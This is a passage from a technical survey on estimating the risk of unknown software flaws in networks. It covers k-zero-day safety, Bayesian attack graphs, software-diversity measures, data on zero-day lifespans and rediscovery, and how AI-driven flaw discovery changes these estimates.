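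The most striking case concerns a backup server. The main server has k = 2, and Wang and colleagues consider three places for the backup:

- In one place, k stays at 2, because the flaw in the file-sharing service that opens the main server also opens the backup.
- In another, k drops to 1. The attacker reaches the backup's neighbour through published flaws in two web servers, then uses one file-sharing flaw to take the backup and, through the connection between them, the main server.
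- In the third, k rises to 3, because the attacker has to get through a mail server and a file transfer server before attacking the two machines that hold the data.

The rise to 3 applies only to an attacker who has to compromise both machines, for instance to destroy every copy. A thief needs only one copy and could ignore the backup, so k for theft would be no higher than 2. An extra copy can't raise k for theft and may lower it.

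### Stuxnet

To show that attackers do combine zero-days, Wang and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), it was meant to sabotage an industrial control system, probably in Iran, by reprogramming the controllers that run the equipment. It exploited four Microsoft flaws that had no patch.

Wang and colleagues write that the worm used all four to spread, but according to Symantec, only two did. One was in the way Windows handles shortcut files and let the worm run from a removable drive. The other was in the print spooler, the service that manages printing, and let the worm move across a local network. The remaining two gave the worm higher privileges on a machine it had already reached.

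The target's k may have been lower than 4, because an attacker can use more zero-days than the minimum. Stuxnet had several ways to spread, including a published Windows flaw that was two years old, network shares, and infected project files for the control software. Symantec thinks it probably used a removable drive to reach the computers that program the controllers, because those computers usually have no network connection. Wang and colleagues would treat that step as a user mistake, which doesn't count toward k. If some machines on the local network also lacked the patch for the old flaw, the plant's k could be as low as 0 under their model, or 1 if escalating privileges still required a zero-day.

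Stuxnet also casts some doubt on the reason for counting zero-days, which is that they don't last long and are therefore hard to collect. Symantec found that other malware was already using the shortcut flaw in November 2008, about 20 months before Microsoft patched it. A security magazine published details of the print spooler flaw in April 2009, 17 months before the patch. Microsoft (2010) credited Kaspersky Lab with first reporting that flaw. Kaspersky then searched its malware collection for other programs that could exploit it and found none, according to its research site Securelist. So at least two of the four flaws had surfaced long before Microsoft fixed them, which gave the attackers plenty of time to combine them with others.

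Wang and colleagues draw sensible hardening advice from the case, but it is not specific to the metric. They recommend more diverse software, stronger isolation, prompt patching, and strict rules on removable drives. They also note that US government guidance for control systems, which recommends separate network zones with firewalls between them, tends to lengthen the shortest attack. They claim that a network hardened this way would be much less susceptible to a threat like Stuxnet, but they had not tested the metric against real attacks.

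### Treating all flaws as equally likely

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their metric treats all zero-days as equally likely, even though people generally consider some operating systems more secure than others. As a result, the metric can rank a less secure network as safer. Suppose that breaking into one network requires an exploit for one carefully written product (k = 1), and an attacker has a 1% chance of having it. Breaking into another requires exploits for two poorly written products (k = 2), and the attacker has an independent 20% chance of having each. The attacker can break into the first network with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.04, so the second is four times as likely to be compromised despite its higher k.

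They suggest giving different types of zero-day different weights or probabilities. They also suggest requiring a larger k when more zero-days are available, if researchers can estimate the number.

Uncertainty about the network itself causes a similar problem. Because the model is deterministic, an analyst who isn't sure whether an insider will help the attacker has to assume either that one will or that none will. Assuming that one will is more cautious, but it lowers k. If the analyst assumes this for every host, k is 0 for every network, and no change to the network can raise it.

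As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues propose in their 2010 paper attaching a probability to the same-flaw relation and calculating an expected count. If there is a 70% chance that two ssh programs share a flaw, an attack on both would count as 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 zero-days. The probability describes how similar the programs are, and the calculation still omits the chance that an attacker holds an exploit for either of them.

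## How do Bayesian networks give unknown flaws a probability?

If an attacker has a working exploit for any given product with probability p, independently of the others, a path that needs k distinct zero-days succeeds with probability pᵏ. This is the simplest way to turn a count of zero-days into a probability, but it covers only one path, and most networks have many.

If m paths each need k zero-days, and no two paths share a product, the attacker reaches the asset through at least one of them with probability

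1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᵐ.

The following example is illustrative and does not come from the literature. One network has a single path to its asset, with k = 1. Another has twenty separate paths, each with k = 2. At p = 0.08, the attacker reaches the asset with probability 0.08 in the first network and 0.12 in the second. The second network is easier to break into, although k-zero-day safety ranks it as safer.

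How often this happens depends on p. It takes about a hundred paths to cancel the advantage of the higher k at p = 0.01, thirteen at p = 0.08, and three at p = 0.5. k is therefore a better guide when attackers rarely have exploits than when they often do.

The calculation also changes if the paths overlap. If all twenty paths begin with the same web server program and differ only in the second product, the attacker can't start without an exploit for that program. The probability drops to 0.08 × (1 − 0.92²⁰), or about 0.065, and the network with k = 2 is again safer. To get a usable probability, an analyst must track which products appear on which paths, and a Bayesian network can do this.

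### Three measures of diversity

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on k-zero-day safety, use a Bayesian network in *Network Diversity* (2016) to study how much a network gains from running a variety of software. They propose three measures, d₁, d₂ and d₃, but only d₃ involves probabilities of attack.

The first measure, d₁, comes from ecology, where researchers convert an uneven mix of species into an equivalent number of equally common species. If fⱼ is the share of installations that run product j, the effective number of products is 1/∏ fⱼ^fⱼ, and d₁ is that number divided by the number of installations. Four installations split evenly between two products have an effective number of 2, so d₁ is 0.5. If three of the four run the same product, the effective number is about 1.75 and d₁ is 0.44.

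An extension of d₁ allows for products that are similar but not identical. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the Chrome browser, published within ten minutes of each other from separate development branches, and found changes in 9,338 of about 75,000 files. About seven out of eight files were the same, so a flaw in one version could easily be in the other.

The metric d₁ ignores how the machines connect. In one example, three web servers run the same program and keep their files on a fourth machine. Giving each web server a different program raises d₁, but a worm that infects one of them can still spread to the rest through the shared files.

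The second measure, d₂, accounts for the connections. It is the smallest number of distinct products on any path to the asset, divided by the smallest number of steps on any path. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has two web servers, an ssh server and a target machine. An outsider can reach the first web server directly, but a firewall blocks access to the second. Either web server can connect to the ssh server, and only the ssh server can connect to the target, which runs both a web service and rsh.

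The shortest attack takes three steps: the first web server, the ssh server and the target. If the attacker uses the web service on the target, the same web exploit works twice and the attack needs only two products, so d₂ = 2/3. The numerator is essentially k, so d₂ also does not depend on how many paths achieve the minimum.

The third measure, d₃, covers all the paths. It is the probability that an attacker who can't reuse exploits reaches the asset, divided by the probability for the network as it is, where the attacker can reuse them.

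### A shared parent node for each product

*Modeling Network Diversity for Evaluating the Robustness of Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) presents an earlier version of d₃, which represents reuse as a link from one exploit to the next. Zhang and colleagues explain it with an example in which an attacker breaks into one web server with probability 0.08, a nominal value based on CVSS, and then attacks a second from there. If the second server runs a different program, the probability of success is again 0.08, so the probability of taking both is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If it runs the same program, the attacker already has a working exploit, and the second step succeeds with probability 0.9. The probability of taking both is then 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, more than eleven times as high.

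This approach requires the attack steps to have a fixed order. The attacker in the larger example can start with the first web server, or break through the firewall and attack the second web server first. Compromising either server makes the other easier to compromise, so the model would need links in both directions, forming a loop that a Bayesian network can't contain.

Zhang and colleagues solve this in the 2016 version with a shared parent node for each product that appears in two or more exploits. The node represents the event that the attacker can exploit that product, and it has probability 0.08. (One diagram in the paper misprints this as 0.008.) Each exploit against the product has the shared node as a parent, along with its usual preconditions. If all the parents are true, the exploit succeeds with probability 0.9, and if any is false, it fails. The order no longer matters because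 the exploits depend on a common cause and not on each other.

Two small examples show what the shared node does. Each has two exploits, and the attacker needs either both of them or just one to continue:

| What the attacker needs | Same product, with a shared parent node | Two different products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both exploits | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648 | 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 |
| Either exploit | 0.08 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0792 | 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.1536 |

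When the attacker needs both exploits, running the same product on both machines makes the attack about ten times as likely. When either exploit is enough, running the same product roughly halves its probability, because a second product would give the attacker a second chance to have the right exploit. Diversity can therefore hurt security, as in the earlier example of the three web servers, and this model, unlike k, shows that.

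The second row also reveals a problem with d₃. The 2014 paper defines d₃ as the conditional probability that an attacker who can compromise the asset now could still do so if every product were different. For the second row, the ratio would be 0.1536/0.0792, or 1.94, which can't be a probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the numerator to the lowest probability that any pattern of sharing can produce. The ratio becomes 0.0792/0.0792 = 1, the best possible score, even though the two machines run the same product. A network can therefore have a high d₃ without being diverse, because a high score means only that more diversity would not help.

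The numbers are also a little inconsistent. An exploit against a product that appears only once succeeds with probability 0.08, but if the product appears twice, each exploit succeeds with probability 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. This means a web server becomes slightly safer when someone installs the same program on another machine, which makes no sense. Using 0.072 throughout would barely change the right-hand column of the table.

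The probability of compromise for the full example network is 0.0052. Every path requires at least one web exploit and one ssh exploit, so the attacker must be able to exploit both products, which has probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. An attacker who can exploit both succeeds about 81% of the time, because any single exploit can fail but there are several routes. The simple formula pᵏ with k = 2 gives 0.0064, which is close to the full network's result.

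Zhang and colleagues compare this with 0.000512, about a tenth as much. That figure is the probability for the shortest path alone, with a different product at each of its three steps (0.08³). They use the shortest path because finding the best possible pattern of sharing is a hard optimisation problem. But the comparison overstates the effect of reuse because it also removes all the other paths. Keeping every path and treating each exploit as a separate flaw with probability 0.08 gives about 0.0011 (a calculation not in the paper). Compared with that figure, reuse makes a successful attack between four and five times as likely.

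### What the parent node represents

Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker's ability to exploit a product as having the knowledge, skills or exploit code to do so, which is close to having a working exploit. The 0.9 is then the chance that the exploit works on a given machine. The model does not represent the attacker's decision to use the exploit.

*VCAO* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in operating systems, instead estimates the probability that a flaw exists. A defender needs this probability when deciding where to look for flaws, but it doesn't indicate whether any attacker has found them. The paper draws an attack graph of a kernel, with functions as nodes. It uses CVSS scores and past defects to give each function v a prior probability φ(v, c) of containing a flaw of class c, such as a particular kind of memory error. The probability that the function has at least one flaw is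 1 − ∏(1 − φ(v, c)), taken over all the classes. Multiplying this by the exploitability of each step gives the probability that an attacker can follow a path.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the parent nodes for different products are independent, even though an attacker who has one zero-day is more likely than most to have others. Shared code can also make products dependent. Suppose two web servers run different programs that contain the same library. The attacker can exploit each program with probability 0.08 as before, but 0.03 of this comes from a flaw in the library and the rest from flaws specific to each program. The probability that the attacker can exploit both is then about 0.033, five times the 0.0064 in the table. An analyst who knows about the library can give it its own parent node.

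Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion with simulations in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. Assuming that different implementations have independent flaws made attacks look harder than they were. The simulations divided each computer's software into applications, library functions and operating-system functions, and gave the attacker an explicit set of exploits.

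Chen and colleagues also found that diversity does not necessarily make a whole network more secure, because much depends on the quality of the added products. In an invented example, ten servers run a product that the attacker can exploit with probability 0.02, so the expected number of compromised servers is 0.2. Moving five of them to a product with probability 0.2 raises the expected number to 1.1. When diversity did help, applying it to several layers of software worked better than applying it to one.

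### Testing the measures on simulated attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested their measures on artificial networks. They started from a few small graphs based on real networks, then added hosts and assigned products to them at random. They simulated two kinds of attack and repeated each experiment 500 times:

- A worm can exploit between one and three randomly chosen products, and its goal is to infect as many hosts as possible.
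- A targeted attacker wants to reach one randomly chosen asset. The number of products the attacker can exploit follows a Gamma distribution, a family of skewed distributions over positive numbers, so some attackers are much more capable than others.

The same level of diversity was more effective against worms than against targeted attackers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that worms can exploit fewer products, so the result partly reflects the simulation's setup. It still suggests that diversity helps less as the attacker's stock of exploits grows.

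Diversity also helped more in well-guarded networks, where attackers could use only 10% of the exploits at the start, than in networks where they could use half. This makes sense because an attacker who must go through several machines in a row is more likely to meet a product they can't exploit.

To compare d₃ with the other measures, Zhang and colleagues convert each probability to an equivalent number of zero-days by taking its logarithm to base 0.08. A probability of 0.000512 equals exactly 3 zero-days, and 0.0052 equals about 2.1. The converted d₃ for the example network is then 2.1/3, or 0.69, close to the d₂ of 0.67. (The formula in the paper has the ratio upside down, which would give values above 1.)

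In the well-guarded networks, the success of both worms and targeted attackers followed d₂ more closely than d₁ or d₃. For targeted attackers in the less guarded networks, d₂ and d₃ did about equally well. So the probabilistic measure, d₃, did not clearly outperform the simpler ratio, d₂, even though the simulations shared the model's assumption that an attacker either can or cannot exploit a given product. Zhang and colleagues suggest tests against real attacks as future work.

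They also simulated a defender who keeps changing the software on each machine so that attackers have to start again. Attackers needed 10 to 15 days to develop an attack on a product. After 40 days, there was no clear relationship between how often the software changed and how often attackers succeeded. Frequent changes interrupt attacks, but they also bring more products onto the network, any of which the attacker may be able to exploit.

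### Leak probabilities

A simpler method gives each node a leak probability instead of adding placeholder exploits. The leak probability is a small chance that the node becomes true because of something outside the model. The idea is much older than its use in attack graphs. The early paper *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* gives the example of an apple tree that may grow too late in the season because of late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn. A base rate of 0.1 covers all other causes.

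With a leak probability λ, the noisy-OR rule becomes

1 − (1 − λ)∏(1 − p).

The leak matters most on machines with no published flaws. In the earlier example of a machine with two vulnerable services, a leak of 0.001 raises the attacker's 0.91 probability of success by less than 0.0001. But if the administrator patches both services, the probability falls to 0.001 instead of 0.

The analyst can put the leak directly into each conditional probability table, so the graph doesn't grow. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* reports that drawing the leaks as separate nodes would have almost doubled the size of CPCS, a large network.

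A leak also helps when analysts add evidence to the network. Suppose investigators find that an intruder controls a machine that no exploit in the graph can reach. Without a leak, the model gives this event a probability of 0 and can't calculate anything from it. A leak makes the probability greater than 0, so the analyst can enter the compromise as evidence and work out which machines the intruder may attack next.

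*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that updates the risk to a network as alarms arrive. If any known attack step against a host succeeds, the attacker controls the host. If all of them fail, the attacker still controls it with probability 0.001. This leak probability accounts for a very motivated attacker using an unpublished flaw.

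They tested the model on 11 virtual machines with about a hundred published flaws. Raising the leak from 0 to 0.15 increased the probabilities only slightly and did not change the ranking of the hosts inside the network. They call the stable ranking "a comforting result", but it is less comforting for zero-days because every host had the same leak, and raising the risk of all hosts together is unlikely to change their order. The model also gives each internal host a 10% chance, a hundred times the default leak, of being the starting point of an attack, for example through phishing. A uniform leak can't represent real differences between hosts, such as one product being much easier to exploit than another, and these could change the ranking.

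The leak also discards most of the structure that placeholder exploits provide. A server with twenty exposed services gets the same leak as a server with one, so removing services doesn't reduce it. In the table that Aguessy and colleagues use, the leak applies even when the attacker controls none of the machines that connect to the host. The probability that a protected database is compromised can therefore never fall below 0.001, however many layers of defence surround it. At 0.08 per layer, an attack through three different products has a probability of 0.000512, which is about half the leak at the database alone.

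Leaks also fail to capture the reuse of one exploit across hosts, because the leaks on different hosts are independent. If two hosts run the same program, the probability that both are compromised through their leaks is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the same flaw can compromise both, the true probability should be close to one in a thousand.

Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest an option between the leak and the shared parent node, though they didn't test it. They would add a single zero-day node for the whole network and link it to every condition the attacker can gain. If the analyst sets this node to true, it works like a leak. If the analyst gives it a probability, it has the opposite problem from independent leaks, since an attacker who has the zero-day can use it against every product. For example, if the node has probability 0.08 and the attacker then compromises each machine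 with probability 0.9, the chance of compromising two machines is 0.0648 whether or not they run the same software, so diversity has no effect.

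## Where do the probabilities for unknown flaws come from?

The diversity model in the previous section depends on one number, the 0.08 probability that an attacker can exploit a given product. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating a separate probability for each product whose reputation or history of flaws allows it. Without such estimates, they use 0.08 for every product. That number is itself an assumption about attackers' capabilities, and they warn that getting such assumptions wrong may weaken security.

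### How a severity score became a probability

Zhang and colleagues derive a probability of 0.08 from CVSS. They treat a zero-day as a flaw with no available remedy, an unconfirmed report and, to be cautious, the highest possible base score. They state that this produces a value of 0.8, which they convert to 0.08. They note that the lowest existing CVSS score was 1.7, which would convert to 0.17, so they consider 0.08 "reasonably low" for a zero-day.

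They don't show how they got 0.8, and the result is hard to reproduce. In version 2 of CVSS, the maximum base score is 10. An unconfirmed report multiplies the score by 0.9 and an unavailable remedy leaves it unchanged, which gives 9. If nobody has shown that the flaw is exploitable, a further factor of 0.85 lowers the score to about 7.7. Dividing by ten gives a probability between 0.77 and 0.9, roughly ten times the published value. Perhaps 0.8 was already the probability and they mistakenly divided it by ten again.

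The number would not be meaningful even with the arithmetic corrected, because the CVSS base score measures severity, not frequency. It combines the damage a flaw could do with how easy the flaw is to exploit, and neither depends on how many people know about the flaw.

Recent data on published flaws show how far severity can be from the frequency of exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If a CVSS score divided by ten were a frequency, even flaws with the lowest score of 1.7 would be exploited 17% of the time. Attackers will exploit some of the other flaws later, or have already done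 so undetected, but that is unlikely to close a more than seventyfold gap.

The score is also backwards for an attacker who already has a working exploit. CVSS gives an unconfirmed flaw a lower score because the report could be wrong. This makes sense for an administrator deciding what to patch, but the attacker knows the flaw is real from testing the exploit. The lack of public confirmation even helps this attacker, because the vendor is probably not working on a patch. For this attacker, the shared parent node should have probability 1, not 0.08. In the earlier example of two machines running the same product, this change would raise the probability of compromising both from 0.0648 to 0.81.

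### How many zero-days exist at once

An alternative is to start from a count of real zero-days. *Empirical Estimates and Observations of 0Day Vulnerabilities* (McQueen et al., 2009) estimates how many existed on any given day, counting only flaws that someone had discovered but nobody had announced or patched. This excludes undiscovered flaws, which no attacker can use.

The data came from iDefense and TippingPoint's Zero Day Initiative, two programmes that buy flaws from outside researchers and report them to vendors. Both publish a timeline for each flaw. For 491 flaws announced between January 2006 and May 2008, the average time from the report to the public announcement was 132 days.

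McQueen and colleagues then took the publication date of each flaw in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of flaws. They gave each flaw a random lifespan based on the 491 examples and counted back from its publication date to find when it would have become a zero-day. After averaging 1,000 runs, they estimated that about 2,500 zero-days existed on a typical day in 2006, the worst year in their data.

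They found that a much simpler rule gives a similar answer:

zero-days in existence = average lifespan in days × flaws announced per day.

A hotel can estimate its number of guests the same way, by multiplying daily arrivals by the average length of stay. With a lifespan of 132 days, 2,500 zero-days correspond to about 19 announcements a day.

The 132-day figure understates the true lifespan because it starts when the vendor receives a report, not when someone finds the flaw. An unnamed research group gave McQueen and colleagues the discovery dates of 15 flaws. Their average lifespan was 256 days, which raised the estimate for 2006 to about 4,500. Even 256 days may be too short, because a second research group had independently found and disclosed all 15 flaws. The sample therefore excludes flaws that stayed secret because nobody else found them.

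More severe flaws also tended to last longer, averaging 133 days for those with high CVSS scores and 110 days for those with medium scores. McQueen and colleagues had expected vendors to fix the most serious flaws first, and they caution that the difference could be an artefact of their data.

These totals are hard to use in an attack graph. They cover all the software in the database, and many of the flaws were known only to a researcher and a vendor who was already working on a patch. An analyst would still have to estimate how many of the flaws were in a particular product and how many of those a particular attacker knew about.

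### How long exploits last

Data from a private stockpile would be closer to what an analyst needs. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart examined a collection of more than 200 zero-days and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the collection came from an anonymous research group, some of whose members had worked for governments.

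The flaws in RAND's collection remained secret for an average of 6.9 years, according to CyberScoop, nearly ten times the 256 days in McQueen and colleagues' small 2009 sample. Most of the difference is probably because the flaws in the 2009 study were due to be announced publicly, while the owners of RAND's collection had reason to keep theirs secret.

*Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, Ablon's conference presentation of the study, breaks the collection down by vendor and type. Of the 207 flaws, 55 were in Microsoft products, 39 were in Linux, and the rest were in products from 62 other vendors. The exploits included 71 that worked remotely, 76 that worked only for someone already on the machine, and 25 against client software. The standard zero-day placeholder represents remote attacks on a service, so fewer than half of these exploits would fit it. Ablon cautions that the results apply only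 to similar collections.

A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated lifespans from public records of 233 flaws from 2014 to 2022, most of them from a list of zero-days that attackers had used. It measured each lifespan from the last major software release before someone discovered the flaw to the release of the patch. For business infrastructure such as mail servers, the average was 1,115 days, or about three years. These lifespans estimate how long a flaw was available to find and exploit, not how long any attacker had an exploit for it.

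### How often two parties find the same flaw

If flaws are easy to rediscover, a stockpile loses its value quickly and several attackers often hold the same exploit. CyberScoop reports that other people had found about 0.87% of the flaws in RAND's collection after 90 days and 5.7% after a year. Over the full 14 years, the figure was 40%. The researchers could compare the private collection only with public information, so they would have missed flaws that a second group found and also kept secret.

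In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reported a higher rate of rediscovery. They examined more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. For most of these products, they included only high and critical flaws. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw, which could happen only between the first report and the public release of a patch.

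Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered at least once. The rate was 10.8% in Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 21.9% in Android (77 of 352) and 3.5% in OpenSSL (2 of 57). In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The first version of the paper, from July 2017, gave higher rates. Google's automated testing system had filed many duplicate reports, and some people had reported the same flaw twice. Removing these duplicates lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. In the first version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this calculation from the revision.

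The rates for Chrome and Android are about two to four times RAND's one-year figure. Herr and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data and methods. The products they studied attract many researchers, who often use similar tools and earn rewards for reporting what they find. A private group may look for less obvious flaws and has no reason to report them. RAND's sample seems more relevant for estimating whether a rival already holds a secret exploit, but its figure is probably too low because RAND could not see other secret collections.

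Both rates measure how often a flaw that one party has found is also found by another. Neither is the probability that an attacker has an exploit for a given product, because the attacker needs only one suitable flaw in that product, whether or not anyone else has found it.

### How much effort it takes

Effort data come closer to measuring whether an attacker has an exploit, because they concern an attacker who sets out to get one. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, asked security experts how long a professional tester would need to find a new flaw in a software product. They combined the answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions. They estimated that a tester would have at least a 50% chance of finding a high-severity flaw in two weeks, whichever of the studied security measures the developers had used.

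After a flaw was found, the median time to develop a fully working exploit for it was 22 days in RAND's collection, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

These figures make 0.08 look low for an attacker who has chosen a target. If the chance of finding a flaw is 50% in ten working days and the rate is constant, it reaches 8% after about 1.2 working days and 97% after ten weeks. This extrapolation probably overstates the attacker's chances, since the flaw may not be usable from where they are in the network, and flaws in well-tested products may be much harder to find than the experts assumed. But it shows that the probability depends on how much time the attacker spends, which a fixed value for every product and attacker does not account for.

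Maintaining a set of exploits is far more expensive than these times suggest. Tierney and colleagues estimated that a US Marine Corps programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. A weapon is more than a single exploit, so this is not the price of one zero-day.

All of these figures are from before AI systems could find flaws in large numbers. They are still useful as history, but an analyst shouldn't enter them in a model as current values.

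### What AI has changed

The number of flaws disclosed each month doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google's September analysis. Attackers' use of zero-days grew more slowly. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the average number of zero-days exploited each month rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026, although August alone had 22. Exploited flaws of all kinds, including those with patches, rose from 10.5 a month to 18. Google's researchers think most of this increase came from attackers turning published patches and descriptions into exploits more quickly, possibly with AI.

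AI also tends to find flaws useful to attackers. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers attribute much of this difference to research programmes asking AI agents to examine infrastructure and important security boundaries. They also think the public data undercount AI's finds, because the catalogue has no standard label for them and cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without publishing an entry.

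Frontier AI developers now report flaws in large numbers. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI. By July 2026, these had led to only 126 published entries, one of which attackers had exploited, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Some of the other findings may be duplicates or false alarms, but others may be waiting for a patch, which would make them zero-days.

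August's disclosures averaged about 346 a day. If lifespans were still 132 days, the rule that McQueen and colleagues proposed would give about 46,000 zero-days in existence at any moment, eighteen times the 2006 estimate. Much of the increase would be flaws that defenders had found and were about to fix, so a higher count could reflect better security.

Attackers also use AI. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit (SiliconANGLE, *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit*, 2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. Its code included an invented severity score, which was one clue that an AI had written it. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered, and the vendor patched the flaw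 after Google reported it. The article also describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI to analyse flaws and test exploits.

AI can therefore both add to attackers' stockpiles and deplete them. By the hotel rule, the average number of exploits an attacker holds for a product is the number they acquire each year times the number of years each one lasts on average. If AI doubles the rate at which an attacker finds flaws, but defenders find and patch the same flaws in half the time, the stockpile stays the same size. It shrinks if defenders gain more than attackers do. Rediscovery may also become more common, since attackers and defenders who use similar models may find similar flaws.

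However, the two effects don't happen at the same time. An attacker can use a new exploit as soon as it works, while a defender has to report the flaw, wait for a patch and then install it. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to make code harder to exploit eventually, but describes the transition as a critical period of risk. The benefit will probably be uneven too, because a widely used browser gets much more attention from defenders than an obscure management program.

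Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks AI currently helps defenders more than attackers. Poireault reports that Garrity found attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. But this sample contains only published flaws whose finders received credit. Criminals and intelligence agencies don't seek credit, so we can learn little from the 1.3% about what they have found. The slow growth in detected zero-days is somewhat better evidence that attackers have not gained a large advantage, though the count excludes exploits they are saving for later.

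### Why counts miss undetected zero-days

A zero-day enters the public count only after someone discovers the attack, or finds the flaw and traces earlier attacks to it. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its count may miss some zero-day exploitation and may change as past incidents come to light. Every zero-day in that dataset already had a patch. The count therefore covers exploits that have lost much of their value, while defenders worry most about those that still work.

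*Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (Schneier, 2012) quotes the abstract of a paper by Bilge and Dumitras, who looked for zero-day attacks that had gone unnoticed. They searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, and nobody had previously known that 11 of them had been used in zero-day attacks. The method works only for flaws that someone eventually discloses.

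RAND's collection shows more directly what the counts leave out. According to Federal Times, about 40% of its more than 200 flaws were still unknown to the public at the time of the study, which is roughly 80 or more flaws from a single group.

The missing cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. An attacker who uses an exploit against thousands of companies is likely to get caught, while one who uses it twice a year against carefully chosen targets may avoid detection for a long time. Multiplying the public count by some factor corrects the total but not this bias, which is greatest for the most careful attackers.

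### From a yearly count to a probability

The following example converts a count of zero-days into the probability that one well-funded group has an exploit for one imaginary firewall product. Only the first and last inputs come from data.

| Step | Input | Basis | Running result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected zero-days in all products | 11 a month | Google's average for January to August 2026, assumed to continue | 132 a year |
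| Share in this firewall | 2% | Assumption | 2.64 a year |
| Undetected zero-days for each detected one | 1 | Assumption | 5.28 a year |
| Share that this attacker holds | 5% | Assumption | 0.264 a year |
| Time the attacker holds each exploit | 132 days | McQueen and colleagues, assumed to apply here | 0.095 at any moment |

The last row uses the hotel rule: 0.264 exploits a year multiplied by 0.36 years gives an average of 0.095 in hand. If the attacker acquires and loses exploits independently of one another, the number in hand follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having at least one is

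1 − e^(−0.095) ≈ 0.09.

This is close to 0.08, but only by coincidence. The 132 days measures how long vendors took to deal with reported flaws, so it is a poor estimate of how long an attacker can keep a flaw secret. With RAND's average of 6.9 years, the attacker has 1.8 exploits on average, and the probability of having at least one rises to 0.84. That may be too high, because using an exploit makes discovery more likely and AI may have shortened exploit lifespans since 2017.

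The attacker's share matters just as much. Lowering it from 5% to 1% gives a probability of 0.02 with the shorter lifespan, and raising it to 20% gives more than 0.99 with the longer one. An analyst can't determine the right share for a particular group from public data, and may learn more by working out how high the probability must be to change a decision.

The Poisson assumption adds a smaller error. Someone who understands a product well may find several flaws in it at once. For the same average number of exploits, this clustering lowers the chance of having at least one. The calculation also treats every exploit as suitable for the attack, although some may work only after the attacker has logged in to the firewall.

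Even a good estimate from this method could replace only the 0.08 in the shared parent node, because the method estimates whether an attacker has an exploit, not whether the attacker uses it or succeeds. Google's count includes only exploits that attackers chose to use, so it is least informative about a group that keeps most of its exploits in reserve.

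## What can be learned when the probability cannot be estimated?

An analyst who can't estimate the probability of a zero-day can still work out how high it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose an organisation accepts a 1% risk of losing a database, and an attacker must exploit two machines in a row, each running a different product, to reach it. If the attacker has a working exploit for each product with probability p, independently, the risk is p², which stays within the limit as long as p is no higher than 0.1. If both machines run the same product, the risk is p, and the highest tolerable value falls to 0.01. Judging whether p is above or below 0.1 is easier than defending a specific estimate such as 0.08.

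For a single path that needs k distinct zero-days, the highest tolerable p is the kth root of the accepted risk. With an accepted risk of 1% and k = 3, that is about 0.22.

Defenders can also wait for an attack and replace the prior probability with evidence. This works only after the attacker has used the exploit, but it can reveal a flaw that nobody had listed.

### How exploitable would a zero-day have to be?

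In *How we can secure critical infrastructure against zero-day hacks*, Li applies the first idea to industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and centrifuges. The method places one zero-day on an asset and finds how high its exploitability, the chance that an exploit works when the attacker tries it, can rise before the total risk passes an accepted level. Li calls this value the system's tolerance.

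The Bayesian network has three kinds of node:

- A target node is an asset, which is either compromised or intact.
- An attack node connects two targets and represents the attacker's choice of which weakness to use, if any.
- A requirement node is something the operator needs, such as reliable control of the equipment. Compromised assets can violate it.

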